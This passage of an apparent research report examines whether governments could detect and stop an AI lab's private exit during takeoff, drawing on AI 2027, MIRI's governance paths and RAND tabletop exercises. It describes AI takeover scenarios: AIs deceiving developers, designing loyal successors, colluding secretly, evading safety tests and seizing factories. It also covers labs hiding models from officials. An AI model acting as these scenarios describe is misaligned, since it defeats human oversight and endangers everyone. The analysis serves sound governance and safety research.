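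Forecasts of this date are unstable. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized the earlier AI Futures model because changing one parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Officials therefore can't schedule their preparations around a forecast. If takeoff starts in 2028, they have some time to put inspectors in place, but a new president takes office in January 2029 and could face a crisis within weeks.

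### How long officials would take

In the historical cases, governments acted a median of about 20 days after a visible event, and they took three days to act on Fable 5. If a model were hidden, they would also need time to notice it. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for at least six weeks before it was announced, which gives a rough idea of how long an ordinary lab might go unnoticed without trying very hard.

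The table combines such figures into three hypothetical governments. The prepared one has inspectors inside the lab and can issue an order under existing law. The middle one learns of the model after six weeks, decides at the historical median speed and needs a week to put its order into effect. The slow one takes six months to notice a small, secretive team and 63 days to agree on a response, as long as the White House took with its testing framework. It then loses 27 days to resistance, about as long as Anthropic waited for its first court victory.

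| Government | Days to notice | Days to decide | Days to enforce | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared | 7 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Middling | 42 | 20 | 7 | 69 |
| Slow | 180 | 63 | 27 | 270 |

### Two years, six months and three weeks

After takeoff ends, the lab still needs time to achieve its goals. It might be able to achieve them with software alone, for example by publishing a safety method or breaking into its competitors' computers. It might first pause for safety work. Or it might need to do something that stays slow even with superintelligent help, such as building factories or persuading foreign governments to cooperate.

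AI can design a data center in an afternoon, but pouring the concrete and getting electrical transformers and permits takes longer. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Diplomacy is also slow. About two months passed between Trump and Xi agreeing to hold talks on AI and their next meeting, in Shenzhen.

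The next table gives the lab's total time in days. It assumes two weeks for a software-only finish, three months for a safety pause, and a year for hardware or foreign cooperation. It also assumes an outsider could detect the first sign on the day takeoff begins.

| Takeoff | Software-only finish | Finish after a safety pause | Finish after slow physical or diplomatic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 744 | 821 | 1,095 |
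| Six months | 196 | 273 | 547 |
| Three weeks | 35 | 112 | 386 |

If takeoff lasts two years, even the slow government finishes more than 15 months before the fastest exit. To beat the middling government, the lab would have to keep officials from finding out for 717 of the 744 days. At the leak rate assumed earlier for a team of 30, it would have about an even chance of doing so, but 30 people could hardly run a leading lab's entire research program for two years without anyone else noticing. California's law would require eight quarterly summaries in that time, and there would be at least one congressional election. The lab's lead would also have to last far longer than Greenblatt expects. The government could still fail to act, but only because it was unwilling or divided.

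The timing is closest in the six-month takeoff. The middling government responds on day 69, with about four months to spare. The slow government responds on day 270, more than ten weeks after the lab completes a software-only exit. If the lab adds a three-month pause, though, it finishes on day 273, three days after the slow government responds. That pause also uses up the longest lead Greenblatt allows. A careful lab is therefore easier to catch than a reckless one, because checking its system gives officials more time to act. If the lab needed a factory or a foreign partner, the delay would be long enough for all three governments to respond in time.

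In the three-week takeoff, the lab finishes with software alone on day 35, almost five weeks before the middling government acts. Only the prepared government acts in time, with ten days to spare even if the lab can resist from day 21, when takeoff ends. With a pause, the middling government would act with 43 days to spare, but the slow one would still be too late.

Three years of AI progress in three weeks would be about 52 times the recent rate, which is very fast compared with estimates from takeoff models. Davidson and Houlden think that even a year averaging 30 times the recent rate would require a major change in how AI works. A single large training run might also take longer than three weeks.

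It is just as doubtful that a lab could finish in two weeks if its plan requires coercing a nuclear power. Fearon's point that nobody can test a disarming strike in advance also applies to hacking. Rodriguez describes hacking as perhaps the most plausible way to cut leaders off from their weapons, since some command bunkers are 700 meters underground. An attack that disabled 95% of 600 warheads would still leave the enemy with 30. The lab would need more time to improve its odds, and attacking sooner would put other people's cities at risk of retaliation.

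The numbers in both tables are rough, and the result depends as much on when the takeoff becomes detectable as on how fast it is. If nothing detectable happens until the last month of a six-month takeoff, the lab needs to stay ahead of officials for only about six weeks, and the middling government responds too late.

### Can a slow takeoff still produce a decisive advantage?

Kokotajlo once argued that a slow takeoff could still allow a decisive strategic advantage, even though competitors would have years to catch up. During and after the Industrial Revolution, he reasoned, a 30-year lead was plausibly enough for a country to dominate everyone else. If AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed should shrink in the same proportion, so somewhere between about four months and three years might be enough. Technology companies often have leads of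 that size, and one that kept its discoveries secret might maintain its lead for a few years.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step in his argument because he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. Suppose a lab has made 100 discoveries that would take its rivals a year. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold, the rivals need only about five weeks to make them. Kokotajlo estimates that at that pace the lab would need a lead of about three years to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so five weeks is far too short.

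The lead doesn't shrink this way if the lab's progress comes entirely from its own secret work. Kokotajlo compares two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. As both accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind blowing on both cars equally, which stands for published research, the gap in seconds shrinks. Labs whose own AI systems make most of their discoveries are closer to the cars without wind. Kokotajlo thinks that if a single company did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage.

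He imagines a company, or the AI systems that have taken it over, gaining control of the government rather than defeating the US military. It would do this through lobbying, activism and some underhanded methods, all made more effective by AI. This matters when comparing takeoff speed with government reaction time, because a government captured this way may never react.

The usual reply is that a few years of visible progress would make some form of state control almost certain, because governments exist to assert control over decisions this important. Over two to five years, officials could work through the levers that Cheng and Katzke list. On this view, earlier writers expected governments to stay passive mainly because they expected takeoff to be too fast for anyone to notice.

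Both arguments can be right. Kokotajlo's is about whether one project can pull ahead of the others, which a government-controlled project could also do. The reply is about who would be in charge when that happened. Events in 2026 partly support the reply, since officials tightened control over releases within months of seeing what Mythos could do. Several more years like 2026 would probably give the government strong influence over releases, but it could stop a private exit only if it also gained power over internal use.

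### Governments that speed up, guess or blunder

Officials will also have AI, which could read a lab's reports, compare its power use with customer traffic, draft legal orders and plan for emergencies in advance. If this halved the time the middling government takes to notice and decide, but enforcement still took a week, its total would fall from 69 days to 38, still three days too late for the fastest exit in the table. Signatures, court hearings and arguments between agencies would not speed up as much, since they depend on people trusting one another. The lab would probably also have better AI than the officials, because officials would be using models it had already released.

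Slowing the lab down may work better than speeding the government up. A single 90-day wait between models, the longest Amodei proposed in November, would lengthen the 35-day exit to 125 days and give the middling government almost two months to spare. A lab willing to break the law could ignore the wait, but officials would then have a clear violation to look for.

A government could also act before it was sure. If officials considered missing a dangerous project 100 times as bad as investigating a harmless one, they should investigate any rumor they thought had about a 1% chance of being true. At that threshold, they would disturb around 99 innocent projects for each dangerous one they found. That might be acceptable for a demand for information, which takes up some of a lab's lawyers' time, but not for a seizure. Labs that expected officials to act on rumors would have more reason to stop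 their staff from talking, and some would hurry to finish before the next rumor spread.

Acting late could be worse than not acting. On day 180 of the six-month takeoff with a pause, officials would take over a nearly superintelligent system that nobody had yet made trustworthy. They might lock out the researchers who understood it, copy its weights to less secure computers, or order its immediate military use. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that rapid change could give political leaders a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions.

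A government can also act quickly but target the wrong thing. If an 18-day order, like the one on Fable 5, forced a lab to stop its safety work, the lab would lose almost a third of a two-month lead while its competitors kept training.

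## Written scenarios and forecasts of government action

Models of takeoff mostly leave out the government. Written scenarios have to include it, because a month-by-month story must cover what the president does. The writer has to decide when officials learn about a powerful model, what they do first, which legal power they use and who controls the lab at the end.

The best-known scenario is AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which a small team led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the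 team tried to depict the most likely overall level of government involvement, but knew that many specific details were unlikely. The order of events and the size of the government's role therefore deserve more weight than the exact months.

### AI 2027 up to the vote

The leading lab in *AI 2027* is a fictional American company called OpenBrain, three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. The strongest Chinese lab, DeepCent, is about six months behind.

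In the scenario *AI 2027*, China's government is the first to act, and its leader begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026. The labs start by sharing ideas, and over the next year the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go to a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Chinese spies think they could steal the weights of OpenBrain's model, but perhaps only once, so their leaders debate whether to wait for a better one.

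In late 2026 the Pentagon quietly starts buying more from OpenBrain, under a flexible contract that avoids many of the usual purchasing rules. By January 2027 OpenBrain's model Agent-2 triples the speed of the company's work on algorithms and might be able to escape and survive on outside servers. OpenBrain keeps the model private, and according to the notes by Kokotajlo and Lifland, about 200 employees and 50 officials know what it can do.

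In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain voluntarily presents its Agent-2 model to the National Security Council and the Pentagon in February 2027, because only the executive branch could stop the company, and officials might find out about the model anyway. Kokotajlo and Lifland think Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided, too deferential to the president or too poorly informed to intervene. Somebody suggests nationalizing the company, and a staffer writes a memo with options up to a full takeover. The president's advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it, so he only adds security requirements to the company's Pentagon contract.

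Chinese agents steal Agent-2 anyway, using an insider's credentials to copy it in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. The White House places military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team. The president also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

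Over the next six months the government becomes more involved in the company. Everyone working on the models needs a security clearance, which pushes out some foreigners and people sympathetic to AI safety. By August officials are wiretapping employees, and the White House has a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take other labs' data centers and give them to OpenBrain. The Pentagon is preparing a plan for strikes on Chinese data centers. Chinese diplomats ask for arms control without success.

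In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo about it to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas. The White House, which also fears that the company is becoming too powerful, amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of executives and officials. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after employees protest. The committee then has to decide whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4.

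### The race and the slowdown

The AI Futures Project wrote two endings for *AI 2027*. In the first, which seemed more plausible to the team, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 after superficial fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders tell the president there is no reason to stop while they are winning, and he agrees. Officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal that secretly serves their own goals, and in mid-2030 an AI they designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

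In the second ending the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent because of the pause. In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced projects of the five leading competitors in the United States and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The competitors' chief executives accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they join the merged project.

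The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. It must approve any change to the AI's rules, and members can read each other's conversations with the models. China considers war but takes no action, and neither side agrees to slow down. In July 2028 the two countries' AIs negotiate a secret deal, with a public peace treaty as cover. By 2030 a coup that the AIs helped plan has overthrown the Chinese government, and most countries have joined a world government that the United States controls.

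Both endings of AI 2027 give the government a share of control over OpenBrain. Officials act in the month the company briefs them and get seats in its management eight months later. In the second ending, they merge the industry a month after that. In the race ending, OpenBrain loses the sole right to decide about two months before superintelligence arrives. But the company told officials about Agent-2 by choice, so the scenario doesn't show whether they could have found a hidden model in time.

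The slowdown ending resembles the plan in which a careful lab uses its lead to work on safety. OpenBrain uses up a two-month lead and recovers only because the president gives it other companies' chips, which a lab acting alone couldn't get. Lifland told AXRP that the team also tried to write a good ending where slowing down for two or three months wasn't enough. Nothing they wrote seemed realistic, because they couldn't find a believable geopolitical situation that would allow a longer delay.

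### How the predictions have held up

Most of the American government's actions in *AI 2027* happen in 2027, so only the first few can be checked by December 2026. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on measures such as benchmarks, revenue and computing. They didn't grade government action, which is barely mentioned in the chapters on 2025.

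The real government intervened earlier than the one in *AI 2027*. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Mythos because of its hacking ability, nine months before the scenario's fictional company, OpenBrain, withholds Agent-2. Hacking is also the skill that most interests officials in the scenario. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, claims in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that *AI 2027* predicted "something like the fight over Fable".

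AI 2027 anticipates officials taking a close interest in one company's model, but they never restrict its release. In July 2027, OpenBrain launches a model that outside testers consider extremely dangerous in the hands of bioterrorists, and the government allows the release. In reality, the government restricted Fable 5 within days because of a weakness in its safeguards. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the fictional model's safeguards hold.

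The story also makes relations between Washington and the leading lab too friendly. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026, 18 months before anyone in the story plans to use it. The Pentagon wanted a model without usage limits, whereas the president in the story wants chips for a company he supports. Anthropic's early win in California also shows that at least one court was willing to rule against the government, and did so quickly enough to matter.

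In the story, the labs that have fallen behind ask for regulation to slow the leader. In 2026, two of the actual leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, asked for binding rules, but the White House preferred a voluntary accord.

Other government predictions were closer. The military did buy more from the labs, though not quietly. Lawfare reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly promised to put leading models on every Pentagon network, classified or not. According to LawAI, the annual defense law for fiscal year 2026 also requires the department to set up a committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI and AGI. In the story, Britain's AI Security Institute does not know about OpenBrain's best models because the company promised access only before public release. Similarly, reports in September 2026 said the real institute would not get new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

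The scenario's prediction for China was mostly wrong. Beijing tightened its control over AI in 2026 through travel permits, draft export rules and a tiny stake in DeepSeek. It did not merge the labs or gather most new chips in one place, though a shortage of chips would have been a good reason to do so. The scenario gives China about 12% of the world's AI computing capacity in mid-2026. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States that year. The two figures measure different things, since China also uses imported, smuggled and rented chips, but the real shortage may well be worse than the scenario's.

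The theft isn't due until February 2027, and no lab has publicly confirmed one like it.

The most important error for a lab-led exit is the size of the lead. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of other American labs, but Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026 that the real leader was ahead by two months at most. That is at most equal to the shortest lead Greenblatt gives a lone company. A lab with that lead could hardly stop for safety work without being overtaken.

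The authors have also moved their dates later. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, they shifted it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If the government's actions also ran at 65% of the pace, counted from April 2025, the briefing on Agent-2 would move from February 2027 to February 2028. The Oversight Committee would move from October 2027 to about February 2029, a few weeks after a new president takes office.

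Politics may not slow down when the technology does, though, and in 2026 politics sped up. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff adapted the models behind *AI 2027* before publication, expected superhuman coding AI later than *AI 2027* did, partly because governments would intervene. A year later, FutureSearch found many of the scenario's specific predictions uncomfortably close to reality. A government that acts early may delay the takeoff it is reacting to, but *AI 2027* includes little of this effect before the committee's vote.

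### Other paths for the same governments

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the team's next scenario, describes what the team wants governments to do. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but American and Chinese leaders delay it by ten years. They make a verified deal to ban runaway AI self-improvement, and use the time to make AI systems trustworthy and spread control of them widely. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story assumes the government does what the team recommends. It therefore can't support a prediction that leaders will agree to such a deal. It can help people check whether the plan would still work when they go through it step by step, and Kokotajlo says many ambitious AI plans would not.

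MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, has outlined four broader paths. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describes them as follows:

- Off Switch and Halt: countries jointly build the ability to monitor and restrict AI, which could lead to a halt in frontier development.
- US National Project: the United States races to build superintelligence and control AI development worldwide.
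- Light-Touch: the government mostly leaves the companies alone.
- Threat of Sabotage: countries threaten to interfere with each other's projects before anyone gets too far ahead.

These paths are not dated, but they cover outcomes that *AI 2027* leaves out. A country could also move from one path to another. The United States had something close to light touch in 2025 and more control by the summer of 2026. A frightening theft or accident could push it toward a national project or a halt.

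*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes the US government already directly controls AGI development and proposes seven features to make such a project safer. The government would first have to gain that control, and the two endings of *AI 2027* show how much this could depend on whether the companies cooperate.

In the table, the delay runs from when officials learn about the dangerous model to when they share or take control.

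| Scenario | When officials learn | First act | Main instrument | Delay | Who controls the lab at the end | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | February 2027, from the lab | Stricter security terms | Defense contract | 8 months | A joint committee on paper, the AI in practice | Steals the model, later offers concessions for a pause |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | February 2027, from the lab | Stricter security terms | Contract, then the Defense Production Act | 8 months, 9 to the merger | A committee of executives and officials | Steals the model, considers war, signs a treaty |
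| *AI 2040* | Early enough to prevent superintelligence in 2030 | Agreement with China | Verified deal | Control comes before the danger | Control is spread widely, under the deal's limits | Signs the deal |
| MIRI, national project | Undated | Joins the race | State-led project | Undated | The US government | Loses out to American control |
| MIRI, light touch | May not learn in time | Little or nothing | Light regulation | No takeover | The company | Faces no agreed limit |
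| MIRI, sabotage | When intelligence agencies detect a dangerous project | Threatens to interfere | Hacking or force | Undated | Its owners, within limits that rivals enforce | Makes the same threat |
| MIRI, halt | Before the danger, if monitoring works | Builds shared monitoring | International agreement | Undated | Its owners, without frontier training | Stops too |

A private lab finishes its own plan only in the light-touch row. In October 2025 AI Futures Project published another scenario, closer to this report's concern, in which Alex Kastner describes how the chief executive of an AI company could quietly take over the world. A company powerful enough to end the danger from AI on its own would also have the power Kastner worries about, and officials would have trouble telling a careful executive from a dangerous one.

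State ownership is rare in these scenarios, and even Cheng and Katzke have the government buy only a small startup. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander compared OpenBrain's position to a defense contractor's. Aschenbrenner had made the same comparison for his national project a year earlier.

### Stories that share their sources

The similarity between these scenarios is weaker evidence than it looks, because their writers read and work with each other. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked on both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040*, and the "Plan A" in its subtitle is the name of the most cooperative option in his 2025 essay, which also gained ten years of extra time. The estimate that a lone lab has two to nine months comes from the same essay, so its agreement with the scenario is not independent confirmation.

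MIRI's sabotage path closely resembles the MAIM proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, published a couple of months earlier. *AI 2027* cites the same proposal in its passage on China considering war, and it takes its security levels from RAND. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, drew on Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and the *International AI Safety Report* for its own scenarios. Shared assumptions about politicians are a bigger problem than shared data on chips and training runs, because most of these writers know AI labs much better than they know the White House.

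Governments also take part in this work. In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a day-long workshop in Ottawa with a think tank, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. Officials who have rehearsed a crisis might react faster to a real one. If Vance took *AI 2027* seriously, he might also try to prevent the theft or the committee it predicts. If he succeeded, the forecast would be wrong because he had acted on it.

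### Missing steps and missing probabilities

A written scenario has to spell out steps that an argument can skip, which shows readers exactly what they might dispute. For example, the merger in *AI 2027* relies on the Defense Production Act. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that using the law this way would be a political and legal nightmare if the other chief executives resisted, so the story has them agree. The law, which Congress keeps renewing for short periods, would also have to be in force in November 2027. Even then, it lets a president allocate facilities but doesn't clearly let him close five companies' research programs and make them sell their computers.

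Readers can't tell from a scenario how likely its ending is. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance. The committee's 6–4 vote decides between human extinction and an American-led world government, though one member changing sides would have produced a tie. The scenario could as easily have used a 7–3 vote.

Picking the most likely event each month creates the opposite problem. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the more likely outcome would leave it out of all 33 months from April 2025 through December 2027, although it would have a 63% chance of happening at least once. He thinks the team probably included too few such surprises. The order on Fable 5 is the sort of event this method tends to miss.

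Few published forecasts give probabilities for how a government would respond. Forecasting platforms and expert surveys mostly cover when AI will reach some level of ability, and seldom what a government would do about it. *AI 2027* gives figures for computing power, revenue and research speed, but Lifland describes the government's role only as the most likely one, which could mean a probability of 80% or, with five possible outcomes, just over 20%. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of Aschenbrenner's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and the other four as unresolved or too early to judge, but it gives no odds on a state takeover.

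Part of the difficulty is wording the questions. If a platform had asked in April 2025, "Will the US government nationalize a leading AI company before 2027?", the answer would almost certainly be no, and a lab's managers would have learned nothing from it about the export order or OpenAI's two-week wait for approval. "Will the government block the release of a frontier model?" would have been more useful, but forecasters would still be arguing about whether an order that barred only foreigners counts. A question about state stakes would need to distinguish passive shares, like those in Intel, from shares that carry a veto.

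A better forecasting question for a lab planning to pause would be whether any federal official will, by a fixed date, have the legal power to order a named company to stop or continue an internal training run. Forecasters could update their estimates each time Congress votes on a bill such as the FRONTIER Act.

There is little published polling on a government takeover of the labs, and the usual questions about whether AI needs more regulation don't measure how voters would react if a president seized a company. *AI 2027* invents its own polls, in which 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve by July 2027. Officials take seats on the committee partly because of this hostility, but in the race ending it does not lead them to stop.

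## Tabletop exercises with governments and labs as players

Whoever writes a scenario decides what everyone in it does. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the president, the Chinese leadership or the lab, and they can surprise each other, though the organizers still choose the rules. In many published exercises nobody plays the lab, which limits what anyone can learn from them about outcomes led by a lab.

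### Games in which a lab can act

In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Players choose which research to fund from a tree of technologies, which partly determines how fast AI advances. In 2024 the organizers reviewed 43 games from a four-year period. The review drew on the facilitators' experience, so its findings are impressions of what tended to happen.

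Those impressions are discouraging for a lab that wants to act alone. Racing made the games unstable, and companies and states had trouble aligning their interests. Good endings almost always required competitors to cooperate. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Facilitators who already believe in cooperation may be more inclined to let it succeed.

The AI Futures Project had run about 25 exercises by the time it published *AI 2027*. Players take the roles of the US and Chinese governments, the frontier labs, Europe and the AI safety community. One person plays the AIs and draws their goals from a set that includes loyal, disloyal and mixed goals. In one of the variants the project has tried since, play started about nine months before superintelligence, so the rules fixed the speed of takeoff in advance.

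One player published impressions of two of these games. In the first, the American president was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the participants expect a real president to be. The United States led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, while everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

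The player thought bargaining power explained the difference. If talks failed, the United States could still expect to win the race, so China would accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. China had little to offer an American government that wasn't afraid of an AI takeover. It couldn't even persuade partners like Brazil, which feared opposing Washington. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, so a different person playing China might have changed the result.

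The leading lab in the Optimal China game came close to the position a lab-led exit requires. Its AIs were about 20% of the world's AI population at first and slightly more than half at one point. For part of the game it kept its strongest model private and was far ahead of everyone else. But the American labs' safety tests looked for flagrant misbehavior, so they missed that these AIs were seeking power in less flagrant ways. A careful lab that paused to check its model could make the same mistake.

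A power struggle also broke out inside an American lab, and it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives. A government could gain the same control by putting guards in the data center, even if it owned no shares in the company.

Later in the game, conventional missiles destroyed data centers and much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan's chip plants more important. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and Taiwan adds 5 a month. If missiles destroy 80 units, a month of Taiwanese production rises from 5% to 25% of the world's stock. A lab that had lost its data centers would need new chips, and governments would probably decide who got them.

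### RAND's crisis meetings

RAND runs a series of exercises called Infinite Potential. Girven, of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to 13 or 14 players per two-hour session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* claims to have run hundreds.

In the usual format, 10 to 16 people play the president's most senior security officials, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on an imagined crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, and they recommend what the president should do. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they meet again. Nobody plays a lab, so these exercises can't show what a lab would try. They are more useful for studying how people with government experience react to news about a lab.

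### Two Moonshots, turn by turn

The scenario closest to a lab-led exit is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe after six runs.

In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to reach AGI within 12 months. Players must judge whether that deadline is realistic before deciding how alarmed to be.

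In the second turn, a leading American company tells the government that it has reached what it considers AGI, and asks for direct support. Players had to judge a technical claim by a company that would benefit if they believed it. They disagreed about what AGI was, and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether being first would give a lasting advantage.

During the exercise, players often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules to help American labs. They also saw opportunities to give the labs sensitive or even classified data. A lab that accepted classified data would presumably have to accept security rules too, which would move it toward operational integration on the ladder of intervention.

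Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back Chinese work. Those who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage wanted to act more forcefully, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures.

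A lab that planned to pause would have trouble with both groups. The first would want it to go faster. The second might welcome the pause but would want to use it to bargain with China, so the lab would no longer decide when the pause ended. The script of Two Moonshots also requires the lab to ask for help in every run. If a real lab kept its model secret, the events of the game's second turn would not happen.

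### When players reached for sabotage

In RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, China has the lead. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes six sessions from 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that a Chinese AI called LING MAO can find and repair weaknesses in software. The United States starts losing its long-standing access to Chinese networks as the system fixes their vulnerabilities. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American industry, banks and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but doesn't prove it.

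Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it disappeared. Others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They knew very little about what the Chinese system could do, but they were willing to risk retaliation because they feared a permanent shift in power.

If an American lab pulled ahead, Chinese officials could be in the same position. If the lab used its best model to secure its own networks, that would be a sensible defence, but it would also cut off the access that foreign spies relied on. China might steal the weights or damage the project before losing that access.

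Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, bears on pivotal acts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs in which a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Players first have to respond without knowing who did it. A week later in game time, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and are now taking over factories.

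Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait, whereas an attack by a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised.

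A lab that secretly hacked its competitors to prevent a catastrophe would create the same confusion. Each government might suspect the other before it suspected a company, and the hack could start a war. If officials isolated suspect data centers as a precaution, they might cut off the lab's computers without learning that it was responsible.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare scenario covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scripted scenario, China exploits American anger over lost jobs and AI safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence and sabotage in time to respond. The games don't show how likely such an attack is, but they suggest that a rival could hide one behind domestic opposition to a lab.

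### Exercises in other capitals

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed the exercises. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members responding to large-scale cyberattacks that criminals had carried out with FlowGPT, a fictional model backed by the officials' own government. Because of that backing, they had no need to take the model from a private owner.

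RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on Europe draws on 17 further games, played in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. Based on preliminary findings from the 2025 Canadian workshop, CIGI recommended that governments act immediately on the most challenging AI scenarios. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about national leaders trying to bring AGI into their societies amid economic, military and cultural problems. The game is mainly about relations between states.

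### How often did the state take over?

The organizers mostly describe tendencies and publish little data that could be used to calculate how often takeovers or mergers occurred. The table compares what each exercise could have revealed.

| Exercise | Games | Account by | What set the pace of AI progress | Could a lab player act alone? | Theft or force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Organizers | Players' research choices | Yes | Cybersecurity was a recurring theme |
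| AI Futures Project, two variants | 2 | A player | In one, a start about nine months before superintelligence | Yes | Missiles destroyed data centers in one |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | RAND | The script | No | Some players wanted to counter China's progress |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | Newsletter on RAND's report | The script | No | Many players favored sabotage; some suggested theft |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | RAND | The script | No | Players wanted an assertive response if China was guilty |
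| Societal Warfare | 7 | RAND | The script | No | China attacks AI infrastructure in the script |
| Germany, Netherlands, France | 3 | RAND Europe and partners | The script | No | Criminals misuse the model |

Neither of the two AI Futures Project games ended with a lab completing its own plan. In one, governments agreed to pause, and in the other the AIs won. Two games are far too few to estimate a probability, and even six would be weak evidence. If a lab had a one-in-ten chance of completing its plan in each game, organizers who ran six games would see no success about 53% of the time. In 43 games they would almost certainly see at least one, provided that the rules allowed it and they recorded the outcomes.

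At a forecasting workshop, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI past a threshold called AIR-10, assuming that an American developer reached it first by 2035. Their median estimates averaged 34%, with 28% among the forecasters and 40% among the policy experts. Their average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%.

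A project counted as government-led only if the government decided whether training started and stopped, and acquired the finished model for its own purposes. A project in which the government could veto training but the company kept the model would not count. The remaining 66% therefore includes many outcomes in which a lab-led exit would still be impossible.

### Who plays, and who decides

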